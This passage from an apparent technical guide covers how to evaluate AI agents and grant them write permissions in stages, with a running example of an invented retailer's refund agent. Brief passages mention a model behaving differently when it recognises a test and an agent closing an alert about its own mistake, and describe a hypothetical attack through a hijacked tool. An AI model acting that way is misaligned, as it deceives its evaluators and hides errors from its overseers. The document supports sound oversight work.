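In a more recent trial, Gallifant and colleagues used language models to find six side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. Their system assessed in separate steps whether each side effect was present, how severe it was and whether the clinician attributed it to the treatment. It ran on new notes each morning from May to July 2025 and processed 884 in total. Its answers did not affect care, and people then labelled the notes for comparison.

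On older notes, the system had scored an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In the silent trial, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also covered severity, cause and certainty, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier one. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in patients, note templates and clinicians' writing. The system's severity grades matched the human review in 62% of notes, and its judgments about cause matched in 87%.

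The model calls cost about two cents a note, or roughly $18.50 for the whole trial. Human labels would have cost far more, because the 17 staff in the experiment took a median of about seven minutes to label a note by hand, and 884 notes would take about 100 hours at that rate. The retailer should likewise expect adjudicators to cost much more than the model.

Kwong and colleagues' model returned a probability, and Gallifant and colleagues' system filled in labels, so neither trial tested an agent that acts. Gallifant and colleagues' trial also ran in only one health system and didn't assess patient outcomes.

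Silent trials also have little standard practice to follow. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of such trials, led by the university's researchers and published in *Nature Health*. The researchers found no formal guidelines and wide variation in methods and measures. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The researchers are developing guidelines, so they have an interest in showing the need for them, but the two trials above do differ in how they define the correct answer.

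### Outcomes of actions nobody took

In a shadow run, every outcome results from the incumbent's action. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians for 493 hospital admissions. The model's choices matched a set of prescribing standards more closely, but the researchers say this is not evidence that the model was safer or clinically better. The patients had received the clinicians' antibiotics, so nobody could observe how they would have fared on the model's.

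When the clerk and the agent disagree about a refund, the retailer can learn who was right only if the clerk pays it. If the clerk pays for a lamp and the agent would have declined, the warehouse may later find the lamp intact, which supports the agent's decision. If the clerk declines a refund the agent would have paid, the retailer never learns whether the customer would have returned a broken lamp, an intact one or an empty box.

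Off-policy evaluation can recover some of this missing information by using outcomes under one way of making decisions to estimate what would happen under another. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials to get more from existing data before an expensive live trial.

The method relies on the staff not always doing the same thing. Suppose that for damaged goods under $100, clerks pay at once in 90% of cases and ask for a photo in 10%, and that only chance decides which clerk gets which request. The agent would always ask for a photo. Among 1,000 past requests, about 100 show what happened when a clerk did so. Each of them can stand for ten. The usual formula is

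V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢ is what was known about case i, aᵢ is the action the clerk took and rᵢ is the result, such as the money lost. The clerk's probability of taking that action is b, and the agent's is π. Cases where the clerk paid at once get a weight of zero, because the agent never pays at once. Cases where the clerk asked for a photo get a weight of 1/0.1, or ten. If those 100 requests lost the retailer an average of $6 each, the estimate for the agent is also $6 per request.

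The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. If clerks ask for photos mainly when a customer seems dishonest, the 100 cases contain too many dishonest customers. The method can correct for this if the record contains whatever made the clerk suspicious, but not if the clerk was reacting to something unrecorded, such as a tone of voice on the telephone.

The method fails for actions the staff never take. If the agent would close an account after one suspicious claim and no clerk has ever done so, b is zero and there are no cases to weight. The retailer could build a model to predict what those customers would do, but the answer would depend on the model's assumptions. Rare actions are almost as difficult, because if clerks took an action once in 1,000 cases, a single customer would determine the estimate.

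The longer the task, the less often a clerk's choices will match the agent's throughout. Suppose the refund agent takes six steps and a clerk has an even chance of making the same choice at each one. The whole sequence would match in one case out of 64, or about 31 of the 2,000 weekly requests. Strict rules also limit the record, because staff who always follow them leave no record of the alternatives. The retailer can create some variation during the shadow run by having clerks choose at random between two options it already considers acceptable, such as paying at once or asking for a photo. It would need a canary to test actions it isn't willing to let staff try.

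Zhao and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for controlled comparisons on live systems and place shadow runs one grade lower. They audited 22 systems based on language models. Only two of these could make changes, and neither had evidence of the highest grade.

### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) analysed how errors grow when a program trained to copy an expert makes decisions that affect what it sees next. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving sees the road mostly from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it reaches a position that the recordings don't cover, where it may make a worse mistake.

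Their argument can be put in terms of steps. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert creates. If an error had no effect on later steps, the program would make εT errors on average. Now let the program act. The probability that it makes its first error at any particular step is at most ε. That error may take it into an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the first step can then cost T steps, one at the second can cost T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives at most

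ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The first total grows linearly with task length, while the second grows roughly with its square. For a refund agent with six steps and a 1% error rate, the first total is 0.06 wrong steps per request and the second is at most 0.21. Over 2,000 requests, that is 120 wrong steps for the first and up to 420 for the second.

The higher figure is a worst case, because an agent that rereads the order and notices its mistake may recover at the next step. The refund agent also may not have learned from the retailer's staff, so it may be familiar with situations they never created. But an error rate measured in situations the staff created is still weak evidence of how the agent performs in situations it creates itself.

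A shadow target exposes some of these errors within a request, but it doesn't carry them into the next one. Suppose the agent misreads a message and adds a note that the customer has made false claims. In live work, the agent might read that note a month later, decline a genuine claim and add a second note. In the shadow run, the first note disappears with the disposable copy, and the customer's next request starts from the clerk's version of the record.

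In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed letting the program act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the program reached, and training the program on the answers. The retailer can use this idea for scoring by keeping a few shadow targets for several weeks, sending them a series of requests from invented customers, and asking adjudicators to judge the agent's decisions in the records it has created.

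### How people and models respond

Customers can't adapt to an agent whose decisions never reach them. Once it is live, they may learn that it accepts certain explanations more readily than the staff did. Suppose 20 requests a week, each for $80, use a false explanation that the agent would accept. The loss estimated from the shadow record is $1,600 a week. If word spread and the number rose to 200, the loss would be $16,000 a week, with no change in the agent's behaviour. Testers can write dishonest requests during the shadow run, but they can only try the tricks they think of, while real fraudsters see which claims succeed and adjust.

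The clerks' skills may change too. During the shadow run, they decide every request and stay in practice. If the agent later decides most requests, the clerks will see fewer ordinary ones and may become slower or less accurate on the difficult ones it passes to them. Handovers that looked safe in the shadow record may then be less safe, because the record only covers a period when the clerks were in practice.

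Models can also sometimes recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. An agent may therefore behave differently in shadow mode than on live work.

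## How many cases are enough before the agent may act

Suppose the invented retailer runs its agent in shadow mode for four weeks, and adjudicators find no serious error in any of the 8,000 requests. The agent may still make serious errors, because a rare one can easily be absent from 8,000 cases. The retailer can calculate how common such errors could be without appearing in the sample.

### The rule of three

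Let p be the probability of a serious error on one request. If the requests are independent, the probability that n of them in a row contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no serious errors in n requests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious error rate at about 3/n. For 8,000 requests with no serious errors, the bound is 3/8,000, or 0.0375%. At that rate, an agent handling 2,000 requests a week would average 0.75 serious errors a week, or about 39 a year.

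The bound's 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 0.0375%, fewer than 5% of runs this long would be clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.0375%. That probability would depend on what the retailer believed before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* and give an example of the first kind of confidence. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to support the claim that it is at least as safe.

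The n in the formula includes only cases that someone has checked. If a review costs $4, checking all 8,000 requests costs $32,000. Checking a random sample of 1,000 costs $4,000, but even if the sample contains no serious errors, the upper bound is 0.3%, or up to six serious errors a week. The retailer also has to define a serious error before anyone reads the results, or it will be tempted to classify the first one as minor.

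Account closures need a separate count, which grows slowly. At 20 a week, the agent makes only 80 decisions in four weeks about whether to close an account. Suppose it chose to close the account in 40 of them, and adjudicators agreed every time. The upper bound on the rate of wrongful closures would then be about 7%. To lower it to 1%, the retailer would need 300 closures without an error, which would take 30 weeks at 10 closures a week. Microsoft advises observing an agent for two to four weeks, but a period set in weeks doesn't specify how many closures it will include.

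### When cases come in batches

Refund requests often have a common cause. A lorry crash might break 20 lamps and produce 20 similar requests, and an agent that misreads the first may misread them all. Let m be the number of requests in a batch and ρ the correlation between errors on any two of them. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent. If ρ is 1, the agent gets the whole batch right or the whole batch wrong. Correlation increases the variance of the average error rate by a factor of

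1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For batches of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 8,000 requests are then equivalent to about 1,667 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.18%, or 3.6 serious errors a week. If the correlation were 1, they would be equivalent to only 400, one for each batch. The formula describes averages, so it is only approximate for a record with no errors.

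A clean record also gives the retailer no way to estimate ρ for serious errors. It could measure how much minor errors, such as unnecessary requests for a photo, cluster and assume that serious ones cluster as much. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks agents create while they run, accounts for clustering because many of its cases derive from the same 76 source tasks. It randomly resamples whole tasks 5,000 times, keeping each task's cases together, and uses the spread of the results to show how uncertain the score is. The retailer could resample batches of requests in the same way to measure minor errors, but this wouldn't work for serious errors because every resample of a clean record would contain none.

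### Looking again and choosing the best

The 5% in the calculation applies to one run of a length chosen in advance. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.0375% has a 5% chance of completing four weeks without an error. If the retailer discards every run with an error and starts again without changing the agent, it can fit 13 runs into a year, and the chance that at least one is error-free is nearly half.

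Extending the trial after an error seems more reasonable and has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose the retailer finds one serious error in its 8,000 requests. The bound is then about 4.74/n, or 0.059%. Getting back to 0.0375% takes about 12,650 requests with no further errors, so the retailer decides to continue for a little over two weeks. The agent can now pass with no errors in 8,000 requests or with at most one in 12,650. Either test alone would pass an agent with a true error rate of 0.0375% about 5% of the time, but passing the agent if it meets either one raises this to 7.6%. To avoid this, the retailer can plan both tests in advance and allow each a 2.5% chance of passing such an agent. The bound for no errors in 8,000 requests then becomes 3.69/n, or 0.046%.

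Choosing among candidates weakens the bound too. If the retailer tries five agents, each with a true rate of 0.0375% and independent errors, the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 23%. The chance is smaller if the agents tend to fail on the same requests. The simplest solution is to choose an agent using one set of requests and calculate its bound from a new set.

### From an error rate to a spending limit

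The bound also lets the retailer estimate how much it is risking. If the agent pays 1,000 live refunds of $500 each, and a serious error loses the whole amount, the expected loss is at most

1,000 × 0.000375 × $500 = $187.50

or about $188. This assumes that live conditions match shadow conditions, which they may not, because customers and the agent can both behave differently once its decisions take effect. With the clustered bound of 0.18%, the figure is $900.

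The retailer can also start from the expected loss it would accept. If that limit is $1,000, it can allow about 5,300 refunds under the first bound, or about 1,100 under the clustered bound. Account closures reach the limit after far fewer cases. At a 7.2% error rate and $300 per wrongful closure, ten closures have an expected loss of up to $216, more than the 1,000 refunds have under the first bound.

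The expected loss is an average, so the retailer could lose much more. At the 0.0375% rate, the chance of at least one bad refund in 1,000 is about 31%, and each bad refund would cost $500. If a new mistake in the returns policy led the agent to pay all 1,000 refunds wrongly, the loss would be $500,000. The bound does not cover such a change, so the retailer should spread the refunds over several weeks and check the early ones before continuing.

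### Counting what was known before the test

The rule of three leaves out what the retailer knew about the agent before the run. Bayesian inference includes it by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and updating those probabilities with the results. When the record contains few or no errors, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

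If the test finds no errors, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It gives probability θ to the target rate ε and the rest to a rate just above p, the highest rate the assessor would accept. After n clean cases, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this to their self-driving car example. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. One who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

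With the same proportions, the retailer would need about 2,000 clean requests to reach 95% confidence in the 0.0375% bound if its prior confidence were 90%, and about 13,900 if it were 10%. But starting at 90% means already being 90% sure that the agent makes no more than one serious error in about 267,000 requests, and it's hard to see what could justify that for a new agent based on a language model.

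A small doubt about a system's safety can account for most of its estimated risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of someone who is 90% sure that a system has a one-in-ten-million chance of a mishap per mission, but allows a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability of a mishap per mission is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the doubt. Experience without surprises lowers this figure.

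### Letting each stage justify the next

Organisations often run a new system on a small scale first and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They calculate how large the next stage can be by estimating the chance that a given amount of further operation will pass without a mishap.

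Let P be the assessor's prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If it does have one, let u be the probability that it would have stayed hidden in all the operation so far. After a clean record, the probability that k times as much further operation will also be clean is

[P + (1 − P)uᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)u]

Nobody knows u, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. The worst case is a fault that is neither very rare nor common, because a very rare fault would probably stay hidden in the next stage too, and a common one would probably have appeared already. When P is 0.9 and k is 5, the worst u is about 0.7, which gives the 94% that Bishop and colleagues report. After 1,000 clean live refunds, a retailer that had been 90% sure the agent had no such fault could allow 5,000 more with at least a 94% chance of no mishap.

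A weaker prior allows only much smaller steps. If P is 0.5 and the retailer wants a 95% chance of a clean next stage, Bishop and colleagues' results limit that stage to 0.2 times the number of refunds so far. The retailer could pay 200 more refunds after the first 1,000, then 240 more after 1,200, and so on, passing 10,000 after 13 stages. Each stage has at least a 95% chance of being clean, but the same formula guarantees only about a 60% chance that all the stages from 1,000 to 10,000 will be clean. The retailer should decide how much risk it will accept over the whole rollout as well as at each stage.

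Growth also uses up the allowance sooner. Bishop and colleagues consider a vehicle fleet with k = 5. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports five more. If it grows at a constant rate from the start, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more, because the fleet drives more in later years. An agent that handles a larger share of requests each week would also use up its allowance faster.

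The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that mishaps are independent, and that past cases represent future ones. Driving without mishaps in summer is poor evidence about winter, and a quiet February may be poor evidence about returns after Christmas. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained from earlier cases, because the calculation depends on the possibility that the system has no fault.

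That possibility is hard to defend for a complex machine-learning system. Bishop and colleagues find it more plausible for a simple safety monitor with a narrow job, but they also describe a version for systems that may have a very small failure rate. In the refund example, the method suits an ordinary program that blocks a second payment on the same order better than it suits the agent's reading of the returns policy.

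An assessor who doubts that tests are independent can lose confidence as clean results accumulate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that, with some priors, such an assessor's confidence rises during a clean run, peaks and then falls towards zero, because the assessor comes to suspect that a very long clean run reflects a long stretch of easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that more clean tests don't eventually undermine confidence if the assessor gives the system some chance of having no faults at all, as with a simple nuclear protection system.

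Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate with any of these methods. To be 95% confident of no more than one serious error in a million requests, the retailer would need three million clean ones by the rule of three, which would take nearly 29 years at its current volume. Bootstrapping doesn't avoid the problem, because to be 95% confident that a system will run without failure for about 100 times as long as it already has, an assessor needs a prior probability of about 95% that it has no fault. Almost all of that confidence would predate the test, and prior confidence can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

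### After a change of model, prompt or tools

The retailer may want to change the agent before it has finished testing. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study how much a clean record is worth when conditions change but the system does not. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

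After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence that the car met a target of one failure in 1,000 was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised this to 89.9%. The winter record counted for about as much as 120 summer scenarios, and its value levelled off as more scenarios were added. The retailer can't apply that ratio to its 8,000 requests because the ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but the example does show that old evidence can count in part.

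Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to new versions of a car, but an assessor needs grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. A higher overall score is weak evidence of this, because a new model might handle refunds better but wrongly close more accounts, and the record might contain too few closures to reveal the problem.

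If the retailer changes the model, it should restart the count of clean cases for every action. It should usually do the same after editing the prompt, because an instruction about refunds can also affect closures. Tool changes need similar care, since a new tool description or even a new error message can change what the agent does next.

Much of the earlier work remains useful. Tests showing that the payment company refuses the agent's credentials still count if the credentials and permissions haven't changed. The adjudicators' answers remain valid as long as the returns policy is the same, so the retailer can run the new version on the saved requests and have adjudicators read only the cases where its decision differs from the settled answer. This can reveal new errors within hours. But if the team used those requests to improve the prompt, a good result may only show that the team fixed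 the cases it had already seen, so the new version needs a fresh shadow run before the retailer calculates another bound.

The old record is also less useful if it omits what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. As long as there are no failures, a log that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure supports the same conclusions as one that does.

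The two analyses differ after the first failure. In one scenario, the monitor failed once after about 900 billion clean decisions. To restore 95% confidence, the analysis that distinguished between types of failure required about 1,000 times as many further clean decisions as the one that didn't. With weaker prior knowledge, no number was enough. If an assessor thought that a good monitor would almost never fail in a particular way, a single failure of that type is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. A log that records only "failure" leaves out the type, so a calculation that seems cautious can give too much confidence. The retailer's log should therefore separate wrongful refunds, wrongful refusals and wrongful closures. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant updates.

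### What kind of evidence the cases provide

A large sample can't provide evidence about something the test didn't measure. In their survey of agents that help run online services, Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting it comes from, regardless of the number of cases. The right-hand column below applies their grades to the invented refund agent.

| Grade | Setting | Refund example (invented) |
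|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | A written plan for the agent |
| E1 | A benchmark using public or constructed data | Requests that testers have made up |
| E2 | A replay of past production records | Last year's refund requests |
| E3 | A user study, a shadow run or a component in live use | The four-week shadow run |
| E4 | A controlled live comparison that measures benefits and harms | A canary compared with the staff's decisions and losses |

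Their rule is that a claim may not go beyond the highest setting tested. The 8,000 clean requests can support a claim about the agent's decisions on live inputs, but not a claim that it reduces refund losses, because it hasn't paid any refunds. Eighty thousand shadow requests would give a tighter bound but would still be E3 evidence.

The grade also applies only to the part that someone tested. The retailer may have used its order database for ten years, but that doesn't raise the grade of the agent that reads from it. If the retailer tests refunds in a canary but closures only in shadow mode, closures remain at E3.

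The survey found that evidence becomes scarcer as systems gain power to act, because testing an action in live use exposes customers to its errors. Of the two systems in the audit that could make changes, one had evidence from a user study and the other from interactive test environments. The only E4 result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed came from Narya, a system that takes a limited set of preventive actions. Its evaluation compared live outcomes over 15 months. The retailer would likewise need to let its agent pay some real refunds, within a limit such as the 1,000 above, and compare the losses with losses on similar requests that staff decided.

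## Granting write permissions in stages

Before the hypothetical retailer lets its agent pay a real refund, it has to set the write permission, which determines whether the agent can make the payment at all, and the approval rule, which determines whether the agent must wait for a person first. Requiring approval doesn't limit what the agent can access, though people often assume it does because they treat the two settings as a single scale from "supervised" to "autonomous".

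### Permission and approval

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that customers run on the Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, permissions control which resources the agent can reach, and a separate setting, the run mode, controls whether it asks before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards.

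Since the agent may or may not have permission in either mode, there are four combinations. In March 2026, Microsoft described what happens in each when the agent tries to change something:

| Does the agent have permission? | Run mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Review | The agent asks for consent, then acts with its own credentials |
| No | Review | The agent asks for consent, then asks to borrow a person's access |
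| Yes | Autonomous | The agent acts without asking |
| No | Autonomous | The agent asks to borrow a person's access |

Only the third combination lets the agent make changes without human involvement. If the agent has a powerful key but must get approval before acting, safety depends entirely on the person who approves its actions.

In borrowing, an administrator lends the agent their own access for one operation. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent then returns to its own credentials. This avoids a standing permission, but the administrator's access may cover far more than the operation needs. The retailer would do better to issue a key for one refund than to lend the agent a finance manager's login.

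The name of a permission level can also mislead. Microsoft recommends its Reader level for read-only diagnostics, yet every agent at that level also gets a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings. An agent could close an alert about its own mistake without exceeding its permissions.

Approval also leaves gaps, because Review mode requires it only for operations on Azure infrastructure. By default, emails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval, though the customer can set a rule to allow, deny or require approval for each tool. If the refund agent also had an email tool and the retailer's approval rule covered only payments, the agent could promise a shopper an $80 refund before anyone had approved it.

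### When the defaults change

Microsoft has changed these settings several times. In July 2025, it described three modes, including one that was mostly read-only. By March 2026, the run-mode documentation listed two modes and a global setting that limited which modes could be used. The global setting defaulted to Review, which prevented anything from running in Autonomous mode. Incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of fault, also started in Review.

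By June, Microsoft had reversed both. New response plans defaulted to Autonomous, and the global setting applied only to plans and tasks with no mode of their own. The October 2026 version keeps this arrangement but prevents a standard user who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface from choosing a mode above the global one. An administrator can choose a higher mode, and later runs keep the task's own mode.

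In March, customers could leave the global setting on Review and rely on it to stop unapproved actions, but those who still rely on it may have response plans that act without approval. The new default also fits poorly with Microsoft's own recommendation to use Review for production incidents. Customers should set the mode of every plan explicitly and check it again after each update.

Microsoft advises customers to observe the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch only the triggers they always approve to Autonomous. A trigger is the event or schedule that starts the agent's work. Switching triggers one at a time is safer than switching the whole agent, but a trigger that fires twice a week will have produced only four to eight decisions by the end of the observation period.

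A trigger can also lead to more than one action. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the same symptom might lead the agent to restart an application in one case and add capacity in another. After approving ten restarts, a customer might stop requiring approval for that trigger, and the agent could later respond to it with an action nobody has reviewed. This is another reason for the retailer to grant permission by kind of action.

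### Sorting the actions

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In their survey of agents that run online services, Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically.

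It begins by listing every write the agent could make and splitting any tool whose risk depends on how the agent uses it. A $15 refund and a $500 refund go through the same payment tool, but they should count as separate actions. The retailer then asks four questions about each action:

1. **Reversibility:** Who could undo it, how quickly, and would undoing it restore everything? A clerk can delete a false note, but not the decision another clerk made after reading it.
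2. **Reach:** How many customers or records can one call affect, and which other programs respond to the change?
3. **Value:** How much could one error cost, and how many errors could occur before anyone noticed? A wrong $15 refund costs little, but 100 of them before a weekly review cost $1,500.
4. **Verification:** Can something other than the agent establish that the action was right, and how soon?

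An action's worst rating on any risk criterion should determine the stage at which the agent is allowed to perform it. Averaging the ratings might put account closures in the same stage as small refunds because each affects only one customer, even though the suspicion of fraud behind a closure is hard to check.

### Stages for the refund agent

Suppose 600 of the retailer's 2,000 weekly requests are for less than $20 and 900 are for $20 to $100. The table shows one possible order for granting write permissions, and all its figures are invented.

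| Stage | Action | Likely harm from an error | How the retailer checks | Cap | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add internal notes | A false note misleads a clerk until someone deletes it | Software compares notes with orders, and staff read a sample | 500 notes a day | None |
| 2 | Pay refunds under $20 on a 5% canary | Up to $20, rarely recovered | Delivery, warehouse and card-dispute records after 60 days | 10 refunds and $200 a day | A clerk approves each refund |
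| 3 | As stage 2 | As stage 2 | As stage 2 | As stage 2 | None |
| 4 | Pay refunds under $20 on most requests | The same loss, more often | As stage 2, compared with requests left to staff | 150 refunds and $2,000 a day | None |
| 5 | Pay refunds of $20 to $100 on a 5% canary | Up to $100, rarely recovered | As stage 2 | 15 refunds and $1,000 a day | A clerk approves each refund at first |
| 6 | Pay refunds of $100 to $500 on a 5% canary | Up to $500, rarely recovered | As stage 2, plus a second clerk's review | 5 refunds and $2,000 a day | A clerk approves each refund |
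| Any | Close an account | An honest customer leaves, at a cost of about $300 | A clerk reviews the full history | 5 closures a day | A clerk approves each closure |

In stages 2 and 3, the 5% canary gives the agent about 30 requests a week, so it can pay out at most $600 a week. The retailer should assign customers to the canary at random and keep each one in the same group. Otherwise, a customer whom a clerk refused could resubmit the request until it reached the agent. Staff handle the other 570 weekly requests, so the retailer can compare their decisions with the agent's on similar cases over the same period. A bad week at the courier company would then affect both groups and be less likely to distort the comparison.

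A small canary also produces evidence slowly. The agent would need ten weeks to decide 300 requests. Even then, if the staff and the agent each had an error rate of about 5%, the measured difference between them would have a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the retailer could easily mistake an agent with a 7% error rate for one that matched the staff. A 20% canary would reach 300 decisions in two and a half weeks, but it would put up to $2,400 a week at risk.

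With the 60-day wait for outcomes, the full results of a 5% canary with 300 decisions are available almost 19 weeks after the first request. The canary should still stop immediately if a refund goes to the wrong person.

A canary shows how customers respond to the agent, but it may miss organised fraud. Fraudsters have little reason to learn which false story fools the agent while it decides only 5% of small requests, but they have more reason once it decides nearly all of them. In stage 4, the retailer should therefore keep some requests with staff and watch for a rise in claims just below $20.

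### Caps and expiring credentials

A retailer's agent with a $20 limit on each refund could still pay out $80 for a broken lamp by issuing four refunds of $19 and one of $4. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on the total refunded for each order, and a daily cap on the number of refunds to stop an agent that keeps repeating a payment. The payment company, or a separate program that holds the payment key, should enforce the caps so that the agent can't bypass them. When the agent reaches a cap, the remaining requests go to staff.

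The daily cap limits the retailer's loss only if someone looks at the results. If the cap is $200 a day and nobody checks from Friday evening to Monday morning, the retailer could lose $400 over the weekend, plus whatever the agent paid on Friday.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that cover only the resources and operations a job needs and expire when the job is complete. For the refund agent, a small program could check the order and the caps, then issue a key that can refund $15 to the original card within ten minutes. A thief could do far less with that key than with a permanent key to the payment system.

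The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use the agent's account functions and then reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again on every call would limit such an attack.

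Both the permission and the key should expire. If the retailer lets the agent pay small refunds for 90 days, somebody must review the evidence before renewing that permission. Without an expiry date, the permission can remain in force after the staff who remember why they granted it have left. The agent must not be able to renew or widen its own permissions, which the guidance also prohibits.

### Writing the promotion criteria

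The retailer should write the criteria for each promotion before the stage begins, so that the results can't influence them. To move from stage 3 to stage 4, it might require 300 settled decisions by one version of the agent, with no serious errors. That would keep the upper bound on the serious error rate at about 1%. It might also require that refund losses stay within an agreed margin of the staff's losses, and that every refund in the payment company's records appear in the agent's log.

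Zhao and colleagues propose a review before any increase in an agent's authority. Reviewers determine, among other things, which tools can make changes, how the agent expresses uncertainty, how a team confirms success, what triggers a rollback, and which level of testing supports the request for more authority.

One named person should sign each promotion. The guidance says that designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and that organisations should assign responsibility for errors in advance. At the retailer, the head of customer service could sign for refunds because their budget covers the losses, and the finance manager could sign for the caps. The team that built the agent should supply the evidence but not sign, because it has an interest in launching.

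### How much authority existing agents have

Zhao and colleagues classified 22 language-model systems by the most independent behaviour anyone had tested in each. Their audit suggests that researchers have rarely evaluated what the retailer would be attempting.

| What the system did in its evaluation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Gave advice | 14 |
| Chose its own searches but changed nothing | 6 |
| Made changes that a person had approved | 0 |
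| Made certain changes without approval | 2 |

The two systems in the last row limit their writes in different ways. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the actions its software supports and passing the others to engineers. Its evaluation involved 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS assigns repairs to a separate agent and relies on undoing any repair that makes matters worse. Its safety guarantee requires that nothing else changes the system at the same time. It also requires that undoing a change restores the earlier state, which is not possible for a refund once the customer has spent the money.

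The empty row also matters because it describes stage 2 of the retailer's plan. Companies may have more experience with approved changes than the table suggests, since the audit covers published evaluations and doesn't list Azure SRE Agent. But that experience is little help to others unless someone publishes the results.

Narya, which predates language-model agents, predicts failures and chooses actions to prevent them from affecting virtual machines, the software-simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Unlike Nissist and STRATUS, it has controlled results from live use, where its developers ran nine experiments. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to the narrow choice of actions and safety conditions. The developers could compare the actions on real cases because there were few of them and software could measure the outcome. Small refunds share some of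 these features, although the retailer has to wait longer to learn whether a refund was right.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends increasing agents' access and independence in phases, with continuing evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet it also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which implies that some organisations will give agents riskier work. Paying a $15 refund seems low-risk, unlike closing an account, but even a small refund gives the agent access to names and addresses that the retailer may consider sensitive.

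The agencies also suggest looking for a solution that doesn't need an agent. If reviewing a small claim costs $4, the retailer might save money by using an ordinary program to pay every first claim under $10. The program would be easier to test than a language model and would leave the agent with the cases that need judgment.

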